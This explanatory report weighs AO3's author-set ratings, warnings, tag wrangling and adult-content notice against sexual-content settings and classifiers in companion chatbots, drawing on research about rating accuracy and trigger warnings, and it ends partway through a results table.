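# Content ratings and age gates in fan fiction archives as a precedent for sexual content settings in companion chatbots

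## Fan fiction archives, companion chatbots and the argument that links them

Fan fiction is fiction that fans write using characters or settings from an existing work, such as a novel, television series or game. Most fan fiction writers are amateurs who post their stories online for free, many of them in archives, which are websites that store the stories and help readers find them. The best-known archive, Archive of Our Own (AO3), has for years carried sexually explicit stories alongside stories suitable for all ages. It manages the mix with ratings that writers set for their own work, content warnings, filters, and a notice that readers click through before an adult story opens.

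A companion chatbot is an AI system that plays a lasting character and keeps up a personal relationship with its user. Like the fan fiction archives, the companies that run these chatbots now have to manage a mix of adults who want sexual content, adults who do not, and minors. How useful the archives are as a precedent depends on what their ratings and age gates achieved and on how closely a chatbot resembles an archive.

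### Fan fiction and what an archive does

*Erotic Fan Fiction* (Döring, 2021) dates modern fan fiction to the 1960s and the television series *Star Trek*. Fans, mostly women, wrote stories in which Captain Kirk and his first officer Spock, only comrades on screen, become lovers. They shared the stories by letter, in printed fan magazines and at conventions. Websites later replaced the magazines, and fans came to write about thousands of other works and about real people, usually celebrities.

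An archive publishes stories as the magazines did, but without an editor. To post a story to AO3, an author must complete fields that include a rating (from General Audiences up to Explicit, or Not Rated for authors who decline to choose) and warnings. The author can also add free-form tags for anything from the plot to the mood. Readers can search for or exclude any of these. The tags are informative enough that Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *FICSIM*, relied on them to judge how similar long stories are to one another. Nobody at the archive checks a story before it appears, and according to AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ*, volunteers review a work only after someone reports it.

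There are several plausible reasons why so much of this writing is romantic or sexual, but the evidence is rather thin. Döring points out that studies of fan fiction writers mostly use small and biased samples, though they broadly agree that the writers are mainly female, often young, and more visibly LGBTQ+ than the general population. Mainstream film and television rarely show sex or romance from these writers' point of view, and fan fiction lets them write it themselves. The source works also provide material. The Pudding's *Who Gets Shipped And Why?* (2024), a data essay on AO3, traces many popular pairings to friendships and rivalries with a tension that the original never resolves. Among pairings with more than 1,000 stories each, friendships accounted for only 14% of the total. Some readers also prefer erotic text to video pornography because it is discreet and gets past the filters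 that many institutions use to block video, presumably in schools as well as offices.

Most fan fiction is not explicit. *Sex Education of Our Own* (D'Antonio, Scherer and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 15% of AO3 works were rated Explicit in 2024. The share varies between fandoms, the communities of fans around a given work. *I only read it for the plot!* (Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) counted about 22% for Harry Potter, 14% for Percy Jackson and 9% for The Lord of the Rings, excluding works with no specific rating. These figures are rough measures of sexual writing, because the Explicit rating also covers graphic violence and some sexual stories are rated Mature, which is milder. They probably understate how much of what people read is Explicit, since Explicit stories in the Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan sample tended to draw more visits than the rest.

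In late October 2026, AO3's front page listed 18.82 million works, 12 million users and more than 83,250 fandoms. If the 2024 share of 15% still holds, nearly three million of those works are Explicit. The site launched in 2009 with 347 users and 6,598 works, according to an April newsletter from AO3 (2026). AO3 (2026) reported that by June about 250,000 people a month were opening accounts. The number of readers must be higher than the number of users, because most works are open to visitors without an account.

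The Organization for Transformative Works, a nonprofit funded by donations, runs AO3. It founded the site partly in response to removals of fan fiction elsewhere, and its stated goal in AO3's *Content Policy* is "maximum inclusiveness of fanwork content", where a fanwork is any story or other work by a fan. The operators do not remove a story for being offensive. They rely on authors to label such stories and on readers to heed the labels, whereas many commercial platforms might delete them.

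### What a companion chatbot is and how it produces a reply

People usually go to a general assistant such as ChatGPT with a task, whereas a companion chatbot exists for a relationship that continues across sessions. Two American states define companion chatbots in law, and *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) compares their definitions. California's covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's is narrower and requires that the system retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both exclude customer service bots and classify a product by its function, regardless of how it is marketed.

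A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. When a user sends a message, the company's software combines it with other text into a single input for the model. This normally includes the company's standing rules, including any on sexual content; a description of the character, which on some services another user has written; stored notes from earlier sessions; and the recent conversation. The model then generates the character's reply a few letters or a word at a time. Many companies also use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as sexual and not sexual, to check the message, the reply or both, and block text in categories the company prohibits. The reply becomes part of the input for the next one.

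Two features of this process matter when comparing chatbots with archives. The reply does not exist until the user asks for it, so nobody can read it beforehand. It also depends on what the user writes, so the same character under the same rules can produce a chaste conversation with one person and an explicit one with another.

Companion chatbots are already comparable in scale to AO3. Character.AI, where users create characters for one another, had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters in the spring of 2026. According to Rijo, 214 romantic and adult companion apps took in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, about twice what companion apps of every kind earned in the same months of 2025.

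Company policies on sexual content range from prohibition to explicit by design. Character.AI prohibits pornographic content, according to *Is Character.ai Safe for Kids?*, a guide from BrightCanary, which sells parental-monitoring software. The guide also warns that users find ways around the rule. The company's guidelines had the same wording in May and October 2026, according to captures in ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Community Guidelines* (2026). Character.AI ended minors' access to open-ended chats in November 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, attributed the change to several lawsuits and pressure from regulators. OpenAI announced an adult mode for ChatGPT and then shelved it. xAI's Grok is more permissive, with a "Spicy mode" and, in TechSpot's judgement, less strict guardrails. Apps that sell romance or sex outright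 are at the explicit end of the range.

App store age ratings are a poor guide to where a product falls in this range. The advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io, whose research Rijo cites, examined 4,346 companion apps and found that 60% had store ratings that allowed minors. Some of those ratings may be right, since many companion apps are not sexual. But of 306 apps in both major stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play and rated 17+ in Apple's store. Developers supplied the information behind both ratings.

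### The argument from precedent

Archives and chatbots already share some material. Character.AI's users can talk to existing fictional characters, including Marvel's Avengers, so a fan who wants a romance with one of them can look for a story on AO3 or have a chatbot play the part. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. Over a third involved some kind of fiction, and users were especially drawn to fan fiction and erotica. ChatGPT is not a companion product and heavy users dominated the fiction, so the proportions may be quite different on a companion app. Still, these users' tastes resemble those of archive readers. AO3 readers can use tags to find a story with an exact combination of characters, plot and mood, and a chatbot can write one on request.

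Gupta and colleagues are interested in how this affects authors and readers, rather than in ratings or age gates (steps meant to let adults through and stop minors). The six premises below are a reconstruction of the argument from precedent. They are what a person would have to believe to move from "archives have handled sexual content with labels and a notice" to "companion chatbots can handle it with content settings" (controls on how sexual a chatbot's replies may become).

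An archive could be said to have "handled" sexual content if willing adults know what they will find before they open a work, or if minors stay out. A site could inform adults fully and still let minors in. AO3's growth is weak evidence that it informs adults, because people do not usually keep returning to a site that surprises them with content they did not want, but it is no evidence that the site keeps minors out.

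The evidence on teenagers points the other way. According to Döring, many people who write erotic fan fiction started writing fan fiction in their teens, and D'Antonio and colleagues quote the researcher Ruby Parker as saying that fan fiction is many teenagers' first introduction to erotic writing. Neither source gives figures, but AO3 allows accounts from the age of 13 in most countries, so teenage members are to be expected, and the only barrier between them and the explicit stories is the notice on adult works.

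The argument needs each of these premises to be true of archives, and then true again of chatbots:

1. Someone who knows the content can label it before anyone meets it. An AO3 author has written the story, or at least its first chapter, by the time of choosing a rating. Nobody is in that position with a chatbot. The character's creator knows the description, the company knows its rules and the user knows what the next message will ask for, but none of them has seen the reply.

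2. Warnings let people avoid what they do not want. The warnings have to be accurate, and people have to notice them and act on them. In a chat, a warning would also have to arrive before the conversation takes a turn that no one has planned.

3. Sexual content reaches only those who chose it. A reader on AO3 picks a story from a list that displays its rating. A chatbot user picks a character, and may have picked it for company or for an adventure story. The premise fails if the character then introduces sex unasked.

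4. The age gate is good enough for the harm at stake. This is a relative standard. A gate that half of all minors get past might be tolerable for a mild harm and useless against a grave one, so it takes two estimates, one of how many minors get through and one of what happens to them afterwards. Reading a finished story and spending months in a sexual relationship with a character that answers back may well differ on the second.

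5. The law permits the arrangement. AO3 operates under United States law and leaves readers elsewhere responsible for following their own. Companion chatbots have statutes of their own in California and New York, and a rule that protects a site hosting other people's writing may not protect a company whose system produces the text.

6. The operator has no strong motive to weaken the arrangement, and others can see when it fails. Unpaid volunteers run AO3 and, as AO3 puts it, no one involved in creating or managing it profits from it. Anyone who comes across a mislabelled story can report it. For companion products, Rijo describes the depth and duration of the relationship as the commercial metric, and the conversations are private.

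The premises about labels, warnings and choice support the claim that adults know what content to expect. The premise about age gates supports the claim about minors, while law and the operator's motives are relevant to both claims. The precedent could therefore justify content settings for adults even if it offers nothing on keeping children out.

An age gate can be adequate for a chatbot even if it is inadequate for an archive. AO3's operators collect as little personal information as they can. In some European countries, they turn away younger children rather than store the details needed to verify a parent's permission. A chatbot company that already takes card payments could check ages far more strictly. Its age gate might then be adequate, but the evidence for that would be the company's own checks rather than the archives' example.

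## Ratings that authors give their own work

A rating is a single label for how mature a work is as a whole. Fan fiction authors rate their own work, whereas a board usually watches a cinema film and chooses its rating.

### How AO3's ratings work

An author who posts a story to AO3 has five labels to choose from:

- General Audiences: the content should suit all ages.
- Teen and Up Audiences: the content may be inappropriate for children under 13.
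- Mature: the work may contain adult themes, such as sex or violence, in less graphic form than an Explicit work.
- Explicit: the work may contain detailed sex scenes, graphic violence or similar material.
- Not Rated: the author has declined to choose, and the work may contain anything the other four labels cover.

AO3 always accepts Not Rated in place of a specific rating, and Not Rated is the default. If an author ignores the field, the work therefore gets a label that readers should treat as cautiously as Explicit.

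The label applies to the whole work. If a long and otherwise innocent story has one explicit chapter, the author cannot rate that chapter separately and has to pick a label that covers the most intense passage. The label also shows only how intense the content is, so readers have to check the warnings and tags to find out what kind of content to expect.

AO3 has five rating labels but enforces only one distinction among them. *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025), a post by the AO3 volunteers who handle complaints, divides the ratings into two tiers. Readers see a notice about adult content when they open a work labeled Mature, Explicit or Not Rated, but not when they open one labeled General or Teen. A work with graphic adult content must have one of the first three labels. Within each tier the author's choice is final, so the volunteers will not move a work from General to Teen, or from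 Mature to Explicit, however strongly a reader objects. AO3's reason is that people "disagree passionately" about what younger audiences should see. It suggests that authors consider how a film or video game with similar content would be rated.

Suppose an author posts a graphic story and rates it General. The story goes up without a check, and readers open it without seeing the notice. One of them can leave a polite comment asking the author to change the rating, or send the volunteers a report. The report should give the exact location of the graphic passage, preferably with a short quotation, because a volunteer has to find the passage before acting, which can be slow in a story of 80,000 words. If the volunteer cannot find it and the reader does not reply to a request for details, the volunteer closes the report.

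If a volunteer finds that a work has the wrong rating, the author gets an email asking for a new one. If the author does not respond, the volunteers change the rating to Not Rated. They do not delete works for having the wrong rating, and they rarely penalise authors except for undoing a correction, mislabelling works repeatedly, or mislabelling them to harass people. A report can take several months to process. AO3 asks readers not to search for mislabelled works, since duplicate reports slow the volunteers down.

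Correcting a label to Not Rated spares the volunteers from deciding between Mature and Explicit. It also protects readers who filter out all three upper-tier labels. However, readers cannot tell from this label whether the author wanted to avoid spoilers, skipped the field or lost a dispute about the rating.

These rules are fairly stable. The policy behind them took effect in November 2024, and AO3 still used the same wording in late July 2026.

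### Why a rating means "may contain"

An AO3 rating is an upper limit on a work's content. A work rated Explicit does not have to contain explicit content, so an author can give that rating to a gentle story about a coffee shop. AO3's volunteers never require a lower rating. They judge only the text already posted, so a story can stay at General while its author's notes promise explicit chapters later.

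Only a rating that is too low is a violation, so an author who is unsure can always choose a higher label or Not Rated. If ratings meant "must contain", a rating could also be too high, and the volunteers would have to deal with complaints about stories that were too tame. An author publishing a story in instalments could not rate it in advance for an ending they had not yet written.

To avoid explicit content reliably, a reader has to exclude works rated Mature, Explicit or Not Rated, and will miss some harmless stories as a result. That loss seems reasonable on a site as large as AO3. The adult content notice also comes a little late, because visitors can read a work's summary and tags before they reach it, and AO3 allows explicit summaries as long as the work has a suitable rating.

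### Ratings on other fiction sites

FanFiction.Net, which is older than AO3, has long used four levels: K, K+, T and M. The scale has no level for explicit stories because the site does not accept them, and it has removed stories for being too explicit. People who write them have to either post elsewhere or rate their work too low. Literotica's stories are all for adults, so a maturity scale would give readers very little information, and authors instead sort their work into categories by theme. Unlike AO3, Literotica has staff who look at submissions before publishing them.

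Wattpad, a commercial story site, averaged about 76 million users a month in 2025. Its authors choose between two ratings, "Mature" and "Everyone", according to the online safety organisation Internet Matters. AO3 has five labels, but they amount to two for enforcement purposes. The sites differ more in how they handle mislabelled stories. According to Wattpad's *Transparency Report* (2026), moderators review a reported story and decide whether to leave it up, mark it as mature or remove it. Wattpad also uses automated tools to find violations, and people review appeals.

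Wattpad's Mature label also restricts access more than AO3's does. In a statement written before 2023, Wattpad said that it limited access to Mature stories for users under 17 "who have correctly registered their age". An author who mislabels a story on Wattpad can therefore let a young reader past that limit, whereas the same mistake on AO3 removes a notice that the reader could have clicked past. The same statement promised better tools for classifying Mature content, so Wattpad evidently did not think authors' labels were enough. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, warns parents that children may also find inappropriate content in profile names, story titles and comments, which the labels do not cover.

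Smashwords, an ebook store that also distributes books to other retailers, has the most detailed system of these sites. By 2011, a filter hid books from first-time visitors if the author or publisher had rated them adult, according to a reader's comment on the company's blog (Smashwords, 2011). In 2017 its founder, Mark Coker, asked erotica authors to declare which taboo themes their books contained. TeleRead's *smashwords announces new taboo classification scheme for erotica* (2017) reported that the existing book trade categories were too vague to show which books would break the rules of partner retailers such as Barnes & Noble. Smashwords wanted to hold those books back before the retailers removed them.

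Draft2Digital, another distributor, bought Smashwords in 2022 and now runs a similar system. An author first states whether the book is for a general or a mature audience and chooses its subject categories. Depending on the answers, the author may then have to give further details. Draft2Digital's *Knowledge Base* lists six themes that authors of erotica must declare:

- incest, including between step-relatives
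- bestiality
- rape written to titillate
- dubious consent
- sexual slavery
- "age play", in which adult characters pretend to be children

The author ticks a box to confirm that the answers are true, and the software locks or unlocks individual retailers based on those answers. Draft2Digital may close the account of an author who tries to mislead it.

Sources differ on whether these themes are banned. The Alliance of Independent Authors calls them "prohibited themes" in its guide (ALLi, 2025; updated July 2026). On its own page, Draft2Digital treats them as themes to declare and lets retailers decide what to stock. It does refuse some books outright, including any that glorify rape or the sexual exploitation of children.

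An honest label can cost a Draft2Digital author sales. Draft2Digital does not distribute erotica to public library systems or the retailer Bookshop.org, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Amazon has an adult flag that hides a book from ordinary searches, and ALLi reports that many independent authors write "content notes" because they have heard that the phrase "content warning" can trigger the flag. An AO3 author has much less to lose, because no money is involved and Explicit stories tended to draw more visits than others in the sample that Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan studied. Authors probably label their work more honestly when they have little to lose by it, although confirming this would require a direct comparison between the sites.

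Companion chatbot platforms may be closer to the bookshops. Storychat (2026), a service for AI storytelling and character chat, allows mature content on its website but keeps its filter on in the iOS and Android apps. If a platform like this also hid characters labeled mature from its phone apps, creators would have a good reason to rate their characters too low.

### How accurate authors' ratings are

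The accuracy of an author's rating is hard to measure because there is no agreed correct rating to compare it with. In *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, Qiao and Pope (2022) approached the question indirectly by training programs to predict AO3 ratings from the text, assuming that programs should be able to learn the ratings if they were consistent.

The researchers downloaded English-language works, cut them into passages of 2 to 60 sentences, and gave each passage the rating of the work it came from. They then drew the same number of passages from each rating, using 70% of these passages to train the programs and the other 30% to test them. Some programs used weighted word counts, and others were neural networks, including two small language models.

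Qiao and Pope scored the programs using F1, which combines precision and recall. For the Teen rating, precision is the share of passages a program labelled Teen that came from Teen works. Recall is the share of passages from Teen works that the program labelled Teen.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The programs scored between 0.333 and 0.395, where 1 is perfect, when they had to choose among all the ratings using passages of 5 or 10 sentences. Random guessing among four equally common ratings would score about 0.25, so the programs did only somewhat better than chance. Qiao and Pope considered the results useless in practice and switched to an easier task, separating General from all other ratings. Their best score on that task was 0.685, with passages of 60 sentences.

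Qiao and Pope suspected that wrong labels partly explained these low scores. The short passages are probably a bigger problem. Much of an Explicit novel may be conversation, travel and plot, and ten sentences from those parts could just as easily come from a General story, so even a perfect reader could not work out the book's rating from them. The scores rose as the passages got longer, which fits this explanation. The programs were also weak by current standards, so the study provides little evidence of how well a large language model could rate a complete story today.

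For more direct evidence, Qiao and Pope also checked 20 works in each rating by hand. They judged that 15 of the 20 General works were unsuitable for a general audience and that 2 of the 20 Teen works should have been Mature. The content they objected to in the General works included illness, death, dating and profanity, but AO3 leaves the choice between General and Teen entirely to the author, so a story with any of these can be rated General without breaking a rule. Qiao and Pope do not report how many of the General works had graphic content, and they note that they are not professional raters. The Teen figure of 10% is more relevant to the rules AO3 enforces, but with only 20 works, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

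The paper also states that most works have no content rating, which seems to contradict AO3's rule that every work must have one. Most likely, it counts works labeled Not Rated as having no rating. AO3 accepts that label in the required rating field, although it doesn't specify a rating. Even on this reading, the paper gives no figure to support "most".

A better test would have several people read whole works without seeing the author's rating, then compare their judgements with it. *Sex, drugs, and violence* (2016) did part of this. Three annotators scored each of more than 1,000 Wattpad excerpts for sex, substance abuse and violence on a four-point scale. Their judgements are independent of the author but cover only excerpts, not whole stories.

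There seems to be no good estimate of the share of General and Teen works that contain graphic content, which would be the most useful figure for a reader who wants to avoid it. The case for AO3's ratings therefore rests mainly on their design. The author knows the text, has little reason to rate it too low, and can choose Not Rated when in doubt.

### What a chatbot could rate

A chatbot has no finished work to rate. A company could instead label the character, the session (one continuous conversation) or each reply.

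A chatbot character is the closest equivalent to a fan fiction story, and a user who publishes one on a platform such as Character.AI could label it as an author labels a story. Some platforms already sort characters by type. The companion app Linky, for example, has a "Yandere" category, which *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) describes as veering into possessive, obsessive and violent relationships. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that most of the public characters it collected appeared to be fairly harmless fan fiction, but it covers only how people create characters, not how they use them.

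What a character can say depends on the settings as well as its description. *Playing Games with My Heart* found that users of another app, HiWaifu, could make a character more or less flirty. On Storychat, an adult can turn off the filter on the website but not in the phone apps, so the same character may have different limits on different devices. By AO3's logic, the character's label should cover the most intense content that could appear. On a permissive platform, a user could steer almost any character towards sex, including a detective or a maths tutor, so almost all of them would be labelled Explicit and the label, though accurate, would not help anyone choose a character.

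A creator's label could still show what a character is meant for, which would help someone looking for a romance. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay on Character.AI, argues that safeguards should cover how people create, describe and deploy characters as well as what happens in conversations. A label would be one such safeguard, as long as users did not take it as a promise about every reply.

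A chatbot session is like a story posted one chapter at a time. AO3 judges such a story by the chapters already posted. A chatbot company could similarly keep a running rating based on the most explicit content in a conversation so far. This would help a user who wanted to reopen or share an old conversation, but it would come too late to warn someone still in the middle of one.

A session's label is useful in advance only if it works as a limit, which makes it a content setting. If the user chooses Teen, for example, the company promises to keep every reply at Teen or below. It has to control replies that have not been written yet, even when the user pushes for something more explicit. This is harder if a companion chatbot keeps notes from earlier sessions, because a user who chooses Teen today may be talking to a character whose notes describe an explicit conversation from last week.

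The single reply is the only one of the three that a company can check in full before the user sees it. But a reply can be as short as "Yes", which is harmless as an answer to a dinner invitation and may be sexual as an answer to something else. A classifier therefore needs the preceding conversation too, because with the reply alone it is in much the same position as Qiao and Pope's programs were with their short passages.

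### Checking hundreds of replies

Even a very good classifier will miss something if it has enough chances. Suppose a session has a Teen limit and the classifier misses 1% of the replies that go over it. Suppose also that the misses are independent, meaning that a miss on one reply makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the classifier catches all of 200 over-limit replies is then 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%:

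chance of at least one miss = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Over 200 over-limit replies, there is about an 87% chance that at least one gets through, and an average of two do. The chance passes 50% after 69 over-limit replies. For the chance over 200 to fall to 5%, the classifier could miss no more than about one in 3,900.

The 200 replies are only those that would have broken the limit. If one reply in 20 would, it takes about 4,000 replies to reach 200. Someone who talks to a chatbot about cooking may never get one, while someone trying to get around the limit could get 200 quickly.

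A classifier's misses may not be independent. They usually have causes, such as slang it does not recognise, a language it handles badly or a euphemism that the user and the character have settled on, and the same cause can produce one miss after another. In an extreme case, a classifier might catch everything in 99% of conversations and nothing in the remaining 1%. If every conversation had 200 over-limit replies, the classifier would still miss 1% of them overall, but the chance of any miss in a given conversation would be 1%, rather than the 87% expected if misses were independent. The conversations with misses would have 200 each. More generally, when the miss rate varies between conversations around the same average, fewer conversations have a miss than the simple calculation suggests, and those with misses have more of them on average.

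When the classifier blocks a reply, the user may rephrase the request and keep using whatever wording works. An explicit reply that the classifier misses may also make further ones more likely, because it feeds into the next reply. For a user like this, 1% could be far too low, even if it is a fair average for everyone else. But many misses may be only slightly over the limit, and the calculation counts those the same as the worst ones.

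A finished story has the same text for every reader and does not become more explicit because one of them wants it to. If the author rates an explicit story Teen, the rating is wrong for every reader until someone corrects it, and one successful report fixes it for everyone who comes later. An explicit reply that goes undetected in a private chat has usually already reached the only person who will ever see it, so blocking it afterwards achieves very little.

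A reader who opens 200 stories, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrong rating, also has an 87% chance of opening at least one that is misrated. But the reader chooses each story separately and can check its label and summary first, while a chatbot user may choose a character once and then receive hundreds of replies.

### What a company can do that an archive does not

A chatbot company can use a classifier to check each reply before anyone reads it, then block the reply or have the model write another one. AO3 does nothing comparable. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* states that sexual content written jointly with a language model cannot be reviewed before it is posted, but this is true only of review by a person, because conversations move too fast.

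The chatbot does better than AO3 on this measure. In the example above, the company would stop 198 of the 200 over-limit replies on average, while AO3 stops no mislabelled stories before publication. But if most AO3 authors label their stories honestly, relatively few should need stopping. A chatbot relies mostly on its classifier for the rating that an honest author provides on AO3.

Classifiers also block replies that are within the limit. Suppose the classifier in the example wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable replies. Over 4,000 replies, of which 3,800 are acceptable, it would miss two explicit replies and block 38 harmless ones. If the company made it stricter, it would probably interrupt more harmless conversations. By contrast, an AO3 author who is unsure about a rating can choose a higher one without changing the story.

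A company could still borrow AO3's treatment of uncertainty by showing a Teen label only on sessions where it enforces a Teen limit and has published how often that limit fails. All other sessions would be Not Rated by default, whatever the character's creator wrote in the description.

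## Warnings about specific content

A warning is a label for a specific kind of content in a work, such as graphic violence. A happy romance and a story about a rape can both be rated Explicit, and readers need a warning to tell them apart. Many authors also use tags to warn readers, but AO3 enforces only a short official list of warnings. If a story has a rape scene, the author must apply the official warning or formally decline to warn, even if the story is already tagged "rape".

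### The four warnings and the option not to warn

AO3 requires warnings for four kinds of content:

- Graphic Depictions of Violence: the work shows graphic violence directly.
- Major Character Death: a character with a major presence in the work is dead by the end of it.
- Rape/Non-Con: the work shows rape or other non-consensual sex directly.
- Underage Sex: the work depicts or describes sexual activity involving characters under 18.

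The rules apply to what the work itself depicts. Offstage violence and passing references to rape do not need a warning. A character's death needs no warning if the character comes back in a later chapter that is already posted. If the character comes back only in a sequel, the warning is required, because each work is labelled separately. In borderline cases the volunteers defer to the author, so they do not insist on the Rape/Non-Con warning for scenes of dubious consent.

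AO3 calls this list "deliberately minimal". Its founders weighed which warnings users most wanted against which ones a small volunteer team could enforce consistently. The list therefore omits many themes that readers might want to avoid, such as incest and self-harm. It also overlaps little with Draft2Digital's six themes, which reflect what bookshops may refuse to stock rather than what upsets readers.

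An author who does not want to give away a death can choose a fifth label, "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings", which means the work may contain any of the four kinds of content. Authors can also combine this label with a specific warning. If a story contains both a rape and a death, the author can warn about the rape and keep the death a surprise.

A sixth label, "No Archive Warnings Apply", means that the work has none of the four, or only a brief reference to them. If this label appears beside any other warning, readers should go by the other warning. When volunteers find that a required warning is missing and the author does not fix it, they add the "Chose Not To" label, but they never remove a warning.

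Cautious readers have to exclude works labelled "Chose Not To", as they do Not Rated works, so they lose some harmless stories. The option not to warn also makes it hard to count how many works contain a given type of content. Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, found the violence warning on 571,525 of about 7.87 million works, or 7%, but could not tell how many other works were violent.

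### Tags and the volunteers who link them

Writers can use tags for anything the four warnings don't cover, and can put whatever they like in them, including jokes and asides. AO3 has limited each work to 75 tags since August 2021, after one story accumulated more than 1,700 (Kennedy, 2024, *It's not your Tumblr*).

Authors use different words for the same theme, which makes it hard for readers to filter out. AO3 relies on volunteers called tag wranglers to solve this problem. A new tag goes into a queue for its fandom, and a wrangler decides whether to make it a standard tag, link it to an existing standard tag as a synonym, or leave it alone. Nelson and Watson, in *Know the Difference* (2025), explain that wranglers generally wait until three authors have used a tag before making it standard. As an example of a synonym, they give "a body swap with a twist", which wranglers linked to the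 standard tag "Body Swap". The author's own wording stays on the story. Wranglers also group related standard tags under broader ones, so a search for merpeople finds mermaids and mermen.

A reader can therefore exclude one standard tag and avoid stories whose tags describe the theme in dozens of different ways. But the system misses tags that nobody has linked. One guide for AO3 authors, quoted by Kennedy, warns that "eventual romance maybe idk we'll see" will not count as "Eventual Romance". Wranglers also sometimes lose an author's meaning. *Fandom, Folksonomies and Creativity* (Price, 2019) compared tags before and after wrangling for one X-Men couple and found that the volunteers mostly preserved what authors meant. But they had made a tag for a romance between Loki and Storm a synonym of "Marvel", which doesn't help readers find or avoid that couple.

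The wranglers also have a lot of work, since authors were creating 500,000 to 750,000 new tags a month in 2018. However well they do it, they can only link tags that authors have supplied, and an author who leaves out a tag for self-harm breaks no rule.

### What authors warn about

Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, measured how much fan fiction writers use tags to warn readers. They collected nearly all of AO3's public works up to August 2021, about 7.9 million, to which writers had applied tags 53 million times. The researchers drew up 36 categories of warning from the guidelines of eight universities. Twenty-nine were narrow, such as kidnapping, and seven were broad, such as mental health.

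With millions of tags to sort, the researchers labelled only the 2,000 most common by hand, which covered just over half of all tag uses. For the rest, they relied on the wranglers' links. If a standard tag belonged under "abuse", for example, its synonyms and narrower tags usually did too. This let them sort 41 million of the 53 million uses, and the results agreed with their hand labels about 95% of the time.

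About 14% of the distinct tags that could be sorted this way were warnings, but among the 2,000 most common tags the figure was 31%. The paper states that about half of AO3's works carry a warning, though its counts imply about 40%. Either way, AO3 authors include many warnings that no one requires.

The linked tags accounted for 77% of uses but only about a fifth of all distinct tags. A reader's filter probably works well for common themes in common wording, but much less well for rare themes or unusual phrasing.

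Pornography was by far the largest category, applying to more than half of the 1.09 million works in a smaller dataset of works with at least one warning. Authors typically gave such a work three tags that pointed to pornography, compared with one for most other categories, because they described sexual practices in detail. They probably did not do this mainly to put people off. The same tag warns some readers and attracts others, and AO3 does not need to identify which readers are which.

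The researchers also trained programs to assign the 36 warnings from a story's text. The best one found only 40% of the warnings that writers had given their stories, and 72% of the warnings it assigned matched the writers'. These programs were weak by current standards, but it is still true, as the researchers point out, that missing a warning does more harm than adding an unnecessary one.

### Whether people agree on what needs a warning

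A warning on a whole novel does not show which scene prompted it. A later study, *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024), tried to find the scenes. The researchers used keywords to pick out 4,135 five-sentence passages from AO3 stories. Each passage was a candidate for one of eight warnings, none of them sexual: violence, death, war, abduction, racism, homophobia, misogyny or ableism. Three people read each passage, imagining that they had suffered from its theme in the past, and decided whether it needed a warning.

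They often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The average agreement score was 0.35, so the readers disagreed about 65% as often as they would have by chance. All three wanted a warning for only 9% of the passages, partly because ambiguous keywords such as "hit" brought in passages unrelated to violence. The 1,901 passages for which at least one reader wanted a warning are more informative. All three wanted a warning for 19% of those, and only one did for 49%. Readers agreed most about heavy slurs and very graphic descriptions, and were divided about fantasy settings and background mentions.

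This helps explain why AO3's official list is so short and its rules so literal. Volunteers can usually agree on whether a character is dead at the end of a story. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a story is misogynistic, and authors would have good reason to complain about inconsistent rulings.

### How readers respond

Readers do not simply avoid works with warnings. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) took 306,111 works from the 2023 dataset and added the number of public "kudos", AO3's version of likes, that each had received. The works averaged about 150 kudos each. For each of the ten most common warning categories, the study compared the kudos of works with and without the warning and tested whether chance could explain the difference.

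Works in the pornography category averaged 35 more kudos than the others, and those in the sexual abuse category about 19 more. Works with death averaged 40 fewer, and those with blood or gore 23 fewer. Violence made no clear difference. The paper's text states that five of the ten categories had a negative relationship with kudos, but its results list four, and only death and gore were statistically distinguishable from zero.

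Kudos are a poor measure of avoidance, because a reader who sees a warning and leaves does not change the count. The works may also differ in fandom, length and age. Every work in the 2023 dataset had at least one warning, so the comparison is more between different warnings than between warned and unwarned stories. Kovacs and colleagues also report that 73% of a random sample of 1,000 users gave more kudos to works labelled as pornography than to works without the label. But 57% of the works had the label, so many users with no preference would have shown the same pattern.

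Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the content. Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined the results of 12 such studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023). They write in Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* that the studies had more than 7,000 participants and that nearly all of the results came from samples that included trauma survivors.

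Meta-analyses like this one usually report effects as d, the difference between the average with a warning and the average without one, divided by the standard deviation. The figures below are from the 2022 preprint, as reported on Life in Mind's page of the same title. The study counts are from *Caution*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science (APS), which publishes the journal.

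| Outcome | Studies | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the content | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Anxiety before seeing it | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoiding the content | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

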